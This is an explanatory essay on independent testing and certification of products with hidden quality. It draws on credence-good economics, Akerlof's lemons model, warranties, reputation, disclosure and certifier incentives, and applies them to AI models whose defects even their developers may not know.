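# Independent testing for hidden defects: when audits and certificates can show quality that sellers cannot prove

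## Hidden quality and the case for independent testing

Independent testing is the examination of a product by someone who neither makes nor sells it, so that buyers can learn what they could not find out themselves. The practice is old. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848. In 1894 an association of American fire insurers opened a bureau, later Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909. According to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), the fire insurers' bureau gave makers of good equipment a way to set themselves apart from makers of bad equipment.

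A tester of this kind looks for hidden quality, which is a property that matters to the buyer but that the buyer cannot observe before purchase, and sometimes not afterwards either. The hidden property is often a defect, which here means anything about a product that causes harm or failure under some conditions of use. Sellers usually know more about defects than buyers do, but they do not always know much. Advanced AI systems are the clearest current case, because even their developers may be unaware of what is wrong with them.

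### When a buyer can judge quality

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970 and restated the distinction in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A search quality is one that the buyer can check by inspection before paying, such as the style of a dress. An experience quality is one that the buyer can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. A shopper who dislikes the tuna has already paid for it and can only buy another brand next time.

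In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third class, the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Their typical example was repair. A car owner collects the car, the engine runs, and the owner still does not know whether the new part was necessary, or whether the mechanic fitted a new part at all. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, collect some evidence that sellers take advantage of this. One survey by the US Department of Transportation put more than half of auto repairs down as unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. (Doctors' families may differ from other patients in more than what they know, so the Swiss figure is suggestive and no more.)

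The term also has a narrower use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace two strands of research back to Darby and Karni, one of which concerns buyers who do not know what they need. The wider sense is the useful one for product testing, because a buyer may know exactly what they need, such as a car that protects its passengers in a crash, and still be unable to tell whether they got it.

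The classes apply to individual qualities, so a single product can have all three. A car's color is a search quality, its comfort on a long drive is an experience quality, and its behavior in a crash is, for nearly all owners, a credence quality. The class can also depend on the buyer's skill. A patient with medical training can sometimes judge a treatment that another patient has to take on trust. Even a visible failure may teach the buyer little. In Dranove and Jin's example, a driver whose brakes wear out early cannot tell whether the brakes or the driving was to blame.

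### AI models as credence goods

Users of an AI model can see its price, speed and interface, but not its reliability. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) points out that a fluent answer may contain invented citations, a program may fail only in rare cases, and a layperson may find wrong legal or medical advice persuasive. For such uses, the model's quality stays hidden even after the user has bought and used it.

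A high average score does not settle the matter for any particular user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) sets out the difficulty in one equation. The value of using an AI model on a task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q,

where σ²(x) is the model's mean squared error on that task, and q is high when the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. Doing without the AI is worth 0. Take a task on which σ² is 0.5. If q is 2, using the model is worth 0.75. If q is 0.25, because a mistake would be expensive, using it is worth −1, and the user would have done better to leave it alone. The user may know q. What the user does not know is σ²(x) for the task at hand, since published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give only a global picture.

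There is some experimental evidence that people cannot see this kind of quality. Biermann, Horton and Walter, in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (2022), gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and concluded that the participants could not verify how good the algorithm was. According to the revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), the task was to guess the number of dots in an image that held between 942 and 3,084 of them. The algorithm counted dots only near the edges, where there were fewer, and so guessed far too low. Explaining its method made people follow it less but did not improve their guesses. Showing them the correct number after each of the 16 rounds did improve them. The advice was therefore a credence good only until participants saw the correct numbers, when it became something like an experience good. An experimenter can reveal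 the number of dots a minute later, but someone who asks an AI model for legal advice may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never find out.

This does not make AI a credence good for every task. A user who asks for a joke knows at once whether it is funny. In their preprint *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) say that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality before or after use. The market they simulate is closer to one for experience goods, because consumers observe quality after use, but it is so large that one experience does not help with the next choice. Even in this easier setting, participants with no information about individual systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common.

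### Akerlof's market for lemons

A buyer who cannot see quality may get a bad product. Less obviously, good products may never reach the market. Akerlof (1970) showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

The quality x of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner knows the quality of their own car and values it at x, while buyers value the same car at 1.5x. If everyone could see x, buyers and owners could agree on a price for every car. But buyers see only the going price, and they can work out what sort of cars owners will offer at that price.

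At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The cars on offer therefore range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. Buyers value the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price they would pay.

| Price | Quality of cars on offer | Average quality | Average worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
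| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Cutting the price does not help, because each cut drives the best remaining cars out of the market and lowers the average quality. Raising it above 2 does not help either, because every car is already on offer and the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price. Each sale would have created a gain of 0.5x, an average of half a unit per car, and all of that is lost. It follows, as Akerlof argued, that the harm from dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

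The total collapse depends on the numbers in the example. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, every car would sell. Akerlof called the car market a "finger exercise" and chose it for concreteness rather than realism. People do sell used cars, with the help of assurances such as guarantees and brand names. But the incentive problem carries over to other markets. When buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for a good product goes to sellers as a group, so an individual seller has little reason to provide one.

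Akerlof's market breaks down when owners know more than buyers, but he also considered what happens when neither side knows a car's quality. Trade then goes ahead, because the average car is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and any price in between suits them both. An AI developer who is unaware of a defect is like the uninformed owner. The product still sells, and the defect causes harm later, in use. When the seller knows the quality, a tester has to convey it credibly to the buyer, but when nobody knows it, the tester has to discover it.

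### What a test could be worth

An extension of Akerlof's example shows roughly how much a tester could add. Suppose a tester examines every car for free and certifies those of quality 1 or more. Certified cars now average 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to buyers, and at any price between 2 and 2.25 every owner of a certified car will sell. The uncertified cars stay unsold, for the same reason as before. Half the cars change hands, and because they are the better half, this simple pass-or-fail test recovers three quarters of the gains that the market had lost.

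Real tests make mistakes of two kinds. A false pass is a defective product that the test accepts, and a false alarm is a sound product that the test rejects. (The usual terms, "false positive" and "false negative", swap meanings depending on whether a pass or a defect counts as the positive result. For Erlei and colleagues, accidentally choosing a bad AI system is a false negative.)

In the car example, the two mistakes have different effects. Suppose the tester also certifies a fraction f of the bad cars, picked at random from those below quality 1. At a price of 2, the average certified car is worth 1.5 × (1.5 + 0.5f)/(1 + f) to a buyer. If f exceeds one in five, this value falls below 2 and owners of the best certified cars start to withdraw. Once f passes one in four, no price works and the market for certified cars collapses as the original market did. False passes therefore hurt every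 owner who holds a certificate, including those with excellent cars. A false alarm leaves one sound car unsold, at an average combined loss of 0.75 units to its owner and would-be buyer, but if it occurs at random, it doesn't lower the value of other certificates. The exact thresholds apply only to this example, but the asymmetry matters because a tester under pressure from sellers to avoid false alarms can do so most easily by letting more bad products through.

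Akerlof noted that anyone who can identify good cars and guarantee them may earn up to the whole difference between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. Dranove and Jin add an advantage of scale, because one report can serve every buyer, while buyers who hire their own mechanics each pay for the same examination.

### Testing, inspection, audit, verification and certification

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, distinguishes between these words, which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. A used car can illustrate the differences.

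Testing determines characteristics of a product by following a set procedure, such as measuring the car's stopping distance. Inspection is an examination that ends in a judgment about whether the product meets requirements. It can rely on professional experience, as when a mechanic looks under the car and decides whether it is roadworthy. An audit gathers information about a product, process or organization and compares it with requirements set beforehand. An auditor might check a dealer's repair records and workshop procedures without driving a car. ISO/IEC's definition allows a firm to audit itself, but from here on an audit always means a check by someone other than the maker. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as the mileage on the odometer. Validation, as ISO/IEC uses the word, confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

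Certification comes after all of these. StandardsPortal, a website of the American National Standards Institute, defines it as a third party's attestation that specified requirements have been demonstrated. A test result alone is not certification. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, stress that testing produces information on which someone may later base an attestation. They also warn that a product can fully meet a standard and still be dangerous, as a coffee pot might if the standard covers the electrical safety of its cord but not the heating element.

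Testing and auditing cannot replace each other. A tester might send an AI model a thousand dangerous requests and count how many it fulfills, while an auditor might check whether the developer followed its own release procedure.

ISO/IEC also classifies assessments by who performs them. The first party is the maker, including any consultant who works under the maker's control. The second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, including customers, consumer organizations and regulators acting on users' behalf. A third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest. Independence here means freedom from another's control, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory can be independent without being impartial, for example if it hopes that the maker will hire it again.

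### The argument in seven premises

With these terms in place, the case for independent testing goes as follows.

1. Buyers cannot see the quality that matters to them.
2. The seller cannot make that quality believed, even when it is good (warranties and reputation fall short).
3. The test separates good products from bad ones.
4. The sample of tests is large enough to reveal a defect that is present.
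5. The product that the tester examined is the product that the seller sells.
6. The tester reports truthfully.
7. Someone acts on the result, whether a buyer, the seller or an authority.

If all seven hold, independent testing closes at least part of the gap between what sellers can prove and what buyers need to know.

The first two premises establish the need for a tester. Nobody needs a laboratory to judge the style of a dress, or to check a product whose maker can offer a fully convincing guarantee. The other five premises must all be true. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, and thinks they are independent of one another, should be only 59 percent sure of all five.

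Some of the failures are also much easier to notice than others. If buyers ignore a published rating, sales figures will show it. But if the tester ran too few tests or received a specially prepared sample, the certificate looks like a sound one until the product fails. The remaining sections discuss the premises in turn, starting with how sellers can vouch for themselves.

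## Why sellers' own assurances succeed or fail

A seller with a good product can try to reassure buyers without a tester by offering a warranty, relying on its reputation, or publishing what it knows and inviting buyers to check. These assurances do worst with defects that show up rarely, late, or in ways that cannot be traced, and with defects that the seller has not found.

### Warranties as signals

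Any seller can call a product good, but a signal is a costly action that convinces buyers because a seller of bad products would not find it worth copying. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such an action is informative, using education as the example.

In a simple hiring model, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education makes nobody better at the job, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y raises a worker's wage by 1. That raise is worth the cost to the less productive workers only if y is below 1, and to the more productive workers only if y is below 2. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, so employers are right to treat education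 as a mark of productivity. If y is below 1, everyone studies and employers learn nothing.

A warranty likewise shows quality only if it costs a bad seller more than it brings in and costs a good seller less. Suppose 5 percent of one maker's washing machines break down in the first year, and 30 percent of another's do. A warranty that pays $400 for a breakdown in that year costs the good maker an average of $20 per machine and the bad maker $120. If buyers pay $60 more for a machine with the warranty, the good maker earns $40 per machine by offering it, while the bad maker would lose $60. Only the good maker offers it, so buyers can tell the machines apart before any break down.

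A $100 payout would be too small, because it would cost the bad maker only $30 on average and both makers would offer it. With a price difference of $60, the payout has to be above $200 to deter the bad maker and below $1,200 to be worthwhile for the good maker. Buyers also have to be able to collect. If only one breakdown in ten leads to a successful claim, the $400 warranty costs the good maker $2 and the bad maker $12, so the bad maker can profitably copy it.

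A warranty needs to be tied to an event that both sides can recognize. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, points out that this event can be a result of poor quality, such as a breakdown. A car's workmanship is hard to describe in a contract and hard to prove afterwards, but anyone can see that a car has broken down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdowns instead. His model assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality. In practice it also depends on how the owner treats the car, and an owner whose repairs are fully covered has less reason to be careful.

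Dranove and Jin observe that televisions come with warranties while diapers and light bulbs do not, because the sum at stake has to be worth the trouble of a claim. Warranties for hospital care are almost unheard of, because patients have difficulty judging the care even after they receive it. An AI developer could easily promise a refund for every hour that its service is down, but it would have much more trouble writing a warranty against bad legal advice, because the customer may never notice that the advice was bad.

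### Reputation as a bond

A seller with no warranty may still behave well for fear of losing customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) treats future profit as a bond, a sum that the seller forfeits by cheating. The paper makes the generous assumptions that buyers know which firm made what they bought, tell one another about bad products at no cost, and never forget, and that a firm that cheats cannot return to the same industry under a new name.

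Even so, reputation can fail. If competition pushes the price down to the bare cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns nothing extra and has nothing to lose. It will cheat, buyers will expect it to, and they will pay only for the lowest quality. Good products survive only if buyers pay a premium above cost, and the premium has to be large enough that losing it forever is worse than one round of cheating is profitable. With m for the honest profit per period, g for the profit per period from cheating and r for the interest rate, the firm stays honest as long as

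m/r > g/(1 + r).

At an interest rate of 5 percent, this means cheating has to pay more than 21 times as much as honesty to be worthwhile. That margin is comfortable, but it assumes that buyers discover the cheating after a single period. A simple extension of the formula, with one-year periods, shows how quickly the margin shrinks when they take longer.

| When buyers find out that the firm cheats | Cheating pays if its yearly profit exceeds honest profit by a factor of |
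|---|---|
| After 1 year | 21 |
| After 10 years | 2.6 |
| With a chance of 1 in 10 each year | 3 |
| With a chance of 1 in 100 each year | 1.2 |

The ten-year row covers harm that appears late. It also covers rare purchases, if each customer returns only once in ten years and customers do not talk to one another in between. Dranove and Jin give open-heart surgery as an example of something people buy too seldom for experience to help much. The last two rows cover harm that buyers can seldom trace to the product. No row applies to a seller about to leave the business or go bankrupt, since it has no future profit to lose and perhaps no money to pay for the damage.

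Reputation should lead frontier AI developers to protect the qualities that users notice, such as speed and the usual standard of the answers, because their customers come back daily and their familiar names are hard to change. For rare defects that are hard to trace, however, these developers are near the bottom of the table. Suppose an AI model writes a security flaw into one program in ten thousand, and an intruder finds one of the flaws two years later. The victim would have to work out which program let the intruder in, and then who or what wrote the faulty line.

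### Free claims on eBay

Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tested sellers' claims by buying baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their physical condition. Professional graders score a card out of 10 for $6 to $20, but many eBay sellers offered ungraded cards and stated their own grade.

For seven months in 2001 the researchers followed 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards, 372 of them for ungraded copies. Allowing for other differences between auctions, buyers paid 33 percent more for an ungraded card when the seller claimed a grade of 9, and 51 percent more when the seller claimed a 10, than when the claim was below 9. But buyers did not fully believe the claims. In May 2001 a Ken Griffey Jr. card professionally graded 10 sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers called a 10 averaged $94. Given that difference, an owner who really expected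 a 10 would have paid for professional grading.

Then the researchers bought 107 ungraded cards, roughly half from the sellers who made the highest claims and half from sellers who made moderate claims or none, and sent the cards to a grader. The authentic cards averaged 7.30 in the high-claim group and 7.37 in the other, which is no real difference. Leaving aside seven cards that arrived late, 11 of the purchases turned out to be counterfeits or never arrived at all, and 9 of those 11 came from the high-claim group. Buyers were paying extra for a higher risk of fraud. (The price figures come from the auctions that the researchers only watched, because in their own purchases they overbid to make sure of winning.)

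A claim typed into a listing fails Spence's condition because a bad seller can make it for free. eBay's feedback scores did better. Sellers with high scores were less likely to send a fake card or nothing at all, and they made fewer bold claims. But among authentic cards, sellers with higher scores did not tend to send better ones. Jin and Kato think this is because buyers' feedback was mostly about whether the deal went through on time, and rarely about the item's quality.

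Sellers could also abuse the scores, because they could abandon one identity and open another at almost no cost. One seller completed seven auctions honestly, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of those sales. Of that seller's next 27 auctions, 25 ended in fraud, all within a week, and the seller then dropped the account. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the seller had posted a small bond and forfeited it.

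### Two labels for watermelons

*Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2024) found that reputation did not work for fruit stalls in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang, even though they had regular local customers. Repeat business should make reputation more effective there than online, where buyers and sellers seldom meet twice. But every stall sold its watermelons in one pile at one price, although sweetness varied greatly within a pile, and 98 percent of households said that no seller in their market was consistently better than the others. Sellers could tell good melons from bad ones to some extent, by the sound of a knock or the curl of the vine. When customers tried to sort the same melons, the pile they chose was no sweeter than the rest.

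The experiment covered 60 sellers in 60 separate markets over eight weeks. All agreed to sell a premium pile and an ordinary pile for the first two weeks. Some sellers had stickers reading "premium watermelon" put on the melons they chose for the premium pile, some had the same words cut into the rind by laser, and some got no label. The laser machine cost about $8,000. In an earlier survey, consumers said they would pay 23 percent more for a laser-labeled melon than for an ordinary one, but only 4.5 percent more for one with a sticker. The 4.5 percent difference was not statistically significant. Most said they would pay more for the laser label because the laser was expensive and its mark was hard to forge.

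Sellers with the laser label offered sweeter melons in their premium piles than sellers with stickers, and earned 30 to 40 percent more than sellers without labels. The sticker group's profits were not significantly higher than the unlabeled group's. Bai also paid half of the sellers a weekly bonus for sweet premium melons, then stopped without warning. Quality held up in the laser group and appeared to fall in the sticker group. Bai estimates that buyers initially saw a 24 percent chance that a seller with a laser label could pick better melons, but only a 4 percent chance for a seller with a sticker, who would therefore have to sell a great many good melons before buyers paid more.

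However, the sellers got both labels free. The laser worked because buyers thought it was expensive, but a seller with bad melons could have used it as cheaply as one with good melons. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what buyers believe and how sellers respond, but weaker evidence that an expensive label would keep bad sellers out over the long run. The improvement stopped when the free service ended, and a year later none of the 57 sellers the surveyors could find was still separating melons by quality. At the profits in the experiment, a single stall would have needed nearly 12 years to pay off a machine.

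In Bai's theoretical model, a label is also credible only if it costs more than a bad seller could earn with it before buyers catch on. The study estimates that an unsorted melon is sweet 30 percent of the time and a sorted one 62.5 percent. A bad seller with a trusted label therefore overcharges by 0.325 of the value of a sweet melon on each sale, until the first bad melon ends the deception, after 1.4 sales on average. Ignoring interest, a label that costs about half the value of a sweet melon is enough to deter the seller. It can cost this little because the buyer tastes every melon. If buyers recognized only one bad melon in a hundred, the deception would last a hundred times as long and the label would have to cost a hundred times as much.

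An AI developer will have trouble proving its good intentions by spending money on safety research, because the same research would cost a careless developer just as much. The spending can still be a signal if careless developers expect to lose their customers before they earn the money back, but they have no reason to expect that when the defect rarely comes to light.

### Why silence should be bad news

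Signals and reputations matter less if sellers can show buyers the facts. Grossman argued that sellers will do so even if no law requires it, and Paul Milgrom published a closely related argument in the same year.

Suppose sellers have closed boxes that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, with every number equally likely. A seller may label a box with the number inside or leave it blank, but may not lie. If buyers assumed a blank box was average, they would pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 would then add a label, which would lower the average for blank boxes to 25. Sellers with more than 25 would then add labels too, and the average would drop to 12.5. This process, known as unraveling, stops only when buyers assume a blank box is empty. Vague labels wouldn't hide the number either, because a seller who writes "at least six apples" must have exactly six. With seven, they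 would have written "at least seven".

If this held for safety, a seller who declined a free and accurate test would be admitting to the worst possible result. The argument depends on at least five premises, each open to objection.

1. Disclosure and checking cost nothing. If labeling a box costs as much as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 stay silent, and at a cost of 50 nobody labels anything. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who could explain a contribution to ulcer research only by first giving the patient years of medical training.
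2. Sellers cannot lie. The card sellers on eBay could, and did.
3. The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that the seller knows. Otherwise a blank label may mean only that nobody has counted.
4. Everyone agrees on what is better, and has thought to ask. Some customers want an AI model that refuses more requests and others want one that refuses fewer. Buyers who have never heard of a type of defect will not notice that the seller is silent about it.
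5. Buyers assume the worst when a seller says nothing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last premise in the laboratory. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Their stated expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain by withholding did so more. Without repeated feedback on their results, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. The game left out competitors, journalists and others who might warn a real buyer, so it may overstate the problem in some markets. But unraveling was incomplete even though the game removed most other reasons for silence.

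Sellers can profit from silence even if only a few buyers are trusting. In the apple example, suppose one buyer in four assumes a blank box holds 50 apples, while the rest correctly work out the average number in the blank boxes. If a seller meets buyers at random and each pays what they think the box is worth, the seller does better by staying silent whenever the box holds fewer than 20 apples. The trusting buyers then pay for 50 apples and get 10 on average.

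The baseball cards fit this pattern fairly well. About two thirds of the auctions that Jin and Kato followed were for graded cards, and 88 percent of those had a grade of 8 or more, so owners of good cards mostly disclosed their quality. The cost of grading can explain why owners of poorer cards did not, but not why some buyers paid extra for ungraded cards that sellers claimed, without proof, were a 10.

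### Not believed, or not informed

A seller may be unable to prove its quality because buyers don't believe it, as when an honest eBay seller offers an ungraded trading card in fine condition, or because the seller doesn't know the quality itself.

Some of the melon sellers were in both positions. Of the 30 who took Bai's sorting test, 7 made a clear mistake, because a melon in their low-quality pile was better than one in their high-quality pile. A better label would not have helped these sellers sort their melons.

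Sellers' assurances also become less informative when some sellers don't know their own quality, because informed sellers with poor goods can stay silent and be taken for uninformed ones. Suppose half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and buyers cannot tell which half. A blank box may now come from someone who honestly doesn't know, so buyers pay more for it than they would if every seller had counted. Informed sellers with fewer than about 41 apples will therefore leave their boxes blank. Sellers may also prefer not to find out. A developer that tests for a defect and finds it must fix, disclose or conceal it, while a developer that never ran the test can truthfully say that it knows of no such defect.

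Warranties can also mislead buyers when a maker is wrong about its own product. Suppose the maker of the bad washing machines thinks that they break down only 5 percent of the time. It will offer the $400 warranty, expecting to earn $40 per machine, and will lose $60 instead. Buyers at least get compensation, but the warranty misled them about quality because it reflected the maker's mistaken confidence. In an industry where firms often misjudge the quality of their own products, the most generous warranty may come from the firm that has checked its products least carefully.

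AI developers have both problems. A developer that has found and fixed a dangerous behavior can announce it, but a rival that has done nothing can make the same claim, and most customers cannot tell the two apart. The developer can also be wrong about its own model, since it too may have little more than average scores to go by. Giving customers everything the developer knows would address their disbelief, but it would not reveal defects the developer has missed. Whether an outsider would find more defects than the developer does is an open question.

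### Could liability or insurance replace testing?

One reply is that nobody needs to convince buyers in advance if the seller has to pay for whatever goes wrong. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm its mistakes cause has a strong reason to look for mistakes it does not yet know about. Its own tests would be enough, because it would gain nothing by fooling itself. This gives liability an advantage over signaling, which requires the seller to already know its quality.

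Whether liability gives a developer enough reason to test depends on how much it would have to pay. Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $30 million of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The work prevents $80 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay in full will do it. A developer with only $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the same work saves it at most $8 million. It will skip the tests and go bankrupt if the harm occurs. A rich developer may skip them as well if victims can rarely prove where the harm came from. With a one in four chance of having to pay, its expected saving is $20 million, still less than the cost of the work.

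These conditions also weakened warranties and reputation, so liability is least reliable for the same defects. It works better where failures are frequent, visible and modest in cost. For example, if an AI bookkeeping program makes errors that the customer's accountant finds at the end of the year, a contract that makes the developer pay for them may well be cheaper than an outside audit. Courts may still need test results, because where liability depends on whether a developer took reasonable care, a record of its tests before release is some of the best evidence available.

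Compulsory insurance would help when developers are too poor to pay, up to the limit of the policy. But the insurer needs to know how risky each developer is. If it charges them all the same, careful developers overpay and have a reason to leave, as the owners of good cars did in Akerlof's market, and insured developers have less to lose from carelessness. Charging by risk requires either a long record of past claims, which a new kind of AI system does not have, or an examination of the product. Fire insurers set up a testing bureau in 1894 to examine products, and AI insurers that took the same approach would still need testers.

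Insurers also rely on most losses happening at different times. House fires usually do, so premiums from thousands of undamaged houses can pay for the few that burn. But a defect in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week, and the insurer might then be unable to pay for the damage either.

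## What a certificate tells a buyer

When a seller's own assurances are not enough, a buyer may look for a certificate. A certificate is evidence that a product is sound, though rarely proof, and how strong that evidence is depends on how good the test was.

### The chance that a passed product is defective

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a product is defective once it has passed a test:

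P(defective | pass) = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − a)].

Here d is the share of products that are defective, s is the detection probability, and a is the share of sound products that set off a false alarm. The numerator is the share of all products that are defective but pass, and the denominator is the share of all products that pass.

Suppose that 20 percent of products are defective and that the test wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 products, a strong test and a weak test give these results:

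| | Test catches 90% of defects | Test catches 30% of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products that pass | 20 | 140 |
| Sound products that pass | 760 | 760 |
| All products that pass | 780 | 900 |
| Share of passed products that are defective | 2.6% | 15.6% |

A pass on the strong test cuts the buyer's risk from 20 percent to 2.6 percent, while a pass on the weak test cuts it only to 15.6 percent. If a sound product is worth $100 to the buyer and a defective one is worth nothing, the buyer should pay $80 for an untested product, about $97 for one that passed the strong test, and about $84 for one that passed the weak test.

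Both products may carry the same sort of mark. A buyer who thinks the two tests equally likely faces a 9.5 percent risk of a defect and should pay about $90. Sellers who used the strong tester then get $7 less than they would if buyers knew which test the product had passed, and sellers who used the weak tester get $6 more. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. A long list of certified products does not help buyers tell the testers apart, since the weak test passes more products.

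A pass on a weak test is useless to some buyers because it should not change their decision. If a hospital will use a device only when the risk of a defect is below 5 percent, and a weak pass does not bring the risk that low, the hospital should reject the device both before and after the test. If it mistakes the weak certificate for a strong one, it will buy the device and be worse off than if there had been no certificate.

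The rule has a second form that doesn't require knowing how common defects are, which nobody knows for a new kind of product. A pass multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − s)/(1 − a), whatever the odds were before. The multiplier is 0.11 for the strong test and 0.74 for the weak one. If a test fails sound and defective products equally often, the multiplier is 1 and a pass gives no information. Two people who disagree widely about how many AI models have some hidden dangerous behavior can still agree that passing the weak test should lower the odds by about a quarter. They still need an estimate of the detection probability, which is hard to get for a defect that nobody has seen yet.

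Sellers' own choices can make a certificate more informative than the test behind it. Suppose that sellers know their quality and that buyers cannot tell a failed product from an untested one. If only sellers of sound products apply, certified products sell for $100, and the rest sell for about $17 because one in six of them is a sound product that failed by mistake. On the strong test, a seller of a defective product would have a 10 percent chance of gaining $83, an expected gain of about $8, so any higher fee keeps such sellers away. On the weak test, their expected gain is $58, so the fee must be higher than that. Sellers of sound products would pay up to $79, so an expensive weak test can work as a signal. Like a warranty, it fails when sellers don't know their own quality, and the figures in the table then apply.

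### Expert buyers learn less

A certificate can give some buyers new information while telling others only what they already know. Jin, Kato and List (2006), in *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets*, showed this with baseball and other sports cards at a card show in 1997, when the company PSA was the only professional grader. They auctioned four ungraded cards, bought them back from the winners, had PSA grade them on the spot, and auctioned them again within hours to different people. Each auction had 15 dealers and 15 other visitors, for 240 bidders in all.

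| Card and PSA grade | Non-dealers' average bid, before and after grading | Dealers' average bid, before and after grading |
|---|---|---|
| Ripken, 8 | $27.90, then $51.70 | $41.00, then $44.30 |
| Sanders, 7 | $44.30, then $40.20 | $22.00, then $21.10 |
| Thomas, 9 | $66.30, then $96.90 | $75.30, then $83.00 |
| Griffey, 8 | $36.70, then $65.00 | $45.30, then $47.60 |

The non-dealers' bids changed significantly for every card but the Sanders, and they became less scattered for all four. The dealers' bids did not change significantly. With so few dealers per auction, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the dealers had little to learn. When bidders were asked to predict the grades of the ungraded cards, the median dealer was right about three of the four, and the median non-dealer was wrong about all of them.

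So novices mostly learned from the certificate what experts could already see. That information is enough to ease a lemons problem, but not to uncover a defect that the maker has missed.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier that knows a product's exact quality does not have to publish it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. The certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

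Sellers may pay for a certificate even when it gives buyers no information about quality. In a simplified example, products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and each seller knows the value of its own. The certifier charges $49 and gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, and they pay $50 for a certified one, which is the average value of all products. Every seller therefore buys the certificate and keeps $1. Without the certifier, buyers would still have paid $50 for every product, and the sellers would have kept all of it.

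If the certifier published each product's exact quality and charged every seller the same fee, it would earn the most by charging $25. Only sellers with products worth more than $50 would pay, so its income would average $12.50 per product on the market instead of $49.

The result assumes that the certifier has no rival, examines products perfectly and at no cost, and charges everyone the same. It also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products and that buyers gain nothing from better information except a fairer price.

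If the certifier could replace its flat fee with one that depends on value, it could publish the exact value and charge each seller $1 less than that. It would earn about as much as before, and buyers would know the exact value. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves more generally that the certifier's highest possible profit and the efficiency of trade are the same under either kind of fee, and only the amount that buyers learn differs. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators pressed for flat fees because fees that rise with the rating encourage inflated ratings, but flat fees may also give a certifier a reason to publish less.

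Information can also change the total gains from trade, not only how they are divided, because a buyer who knows more about a product may use it differently or buy more or less of it. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) allows for this, and for sellers who only partly know their own quality. In its main example, the gains from trade average 1/4 if buyers know only the overall chance of good quality, 1/3 if they know what the seller knows, and 1/2 if they know the true quality. Although testing is free, the certifier's most profitable policy is not to test, which leaves the average gains at 1/3. The certifier sells an empty certificate at a range of prices, and the price a seller publicly chooses to pay shows how confident that seller is.

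A real test would be worth most to confident sellers, who expect to do well on it. If the certifier offered one to less confident sellers, the confident ones would be tempted to pose as less confident to get it at a lower price, and the certifier would have to leave them a larger share of the gains to prevent that. In other versions of the example, the certifier runs some tests, but always too few. This is more worrying for AI than Lizzeri's result, because a monopoly certifier has good reason to extract what developers already know but less reason to look for defects they haven't found.

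Some certifiers cannot examine the product and have to rely on what the seller reports, as US nursing-home ratings largely do. Corrao finds that a pass-or-fail policy no longer captures all the gains in this case. Certificates may also affect quality itself. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri let sellers choose how much to spend on quality. They find that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals and that the amount it discloses strongly affects what sellers produce.

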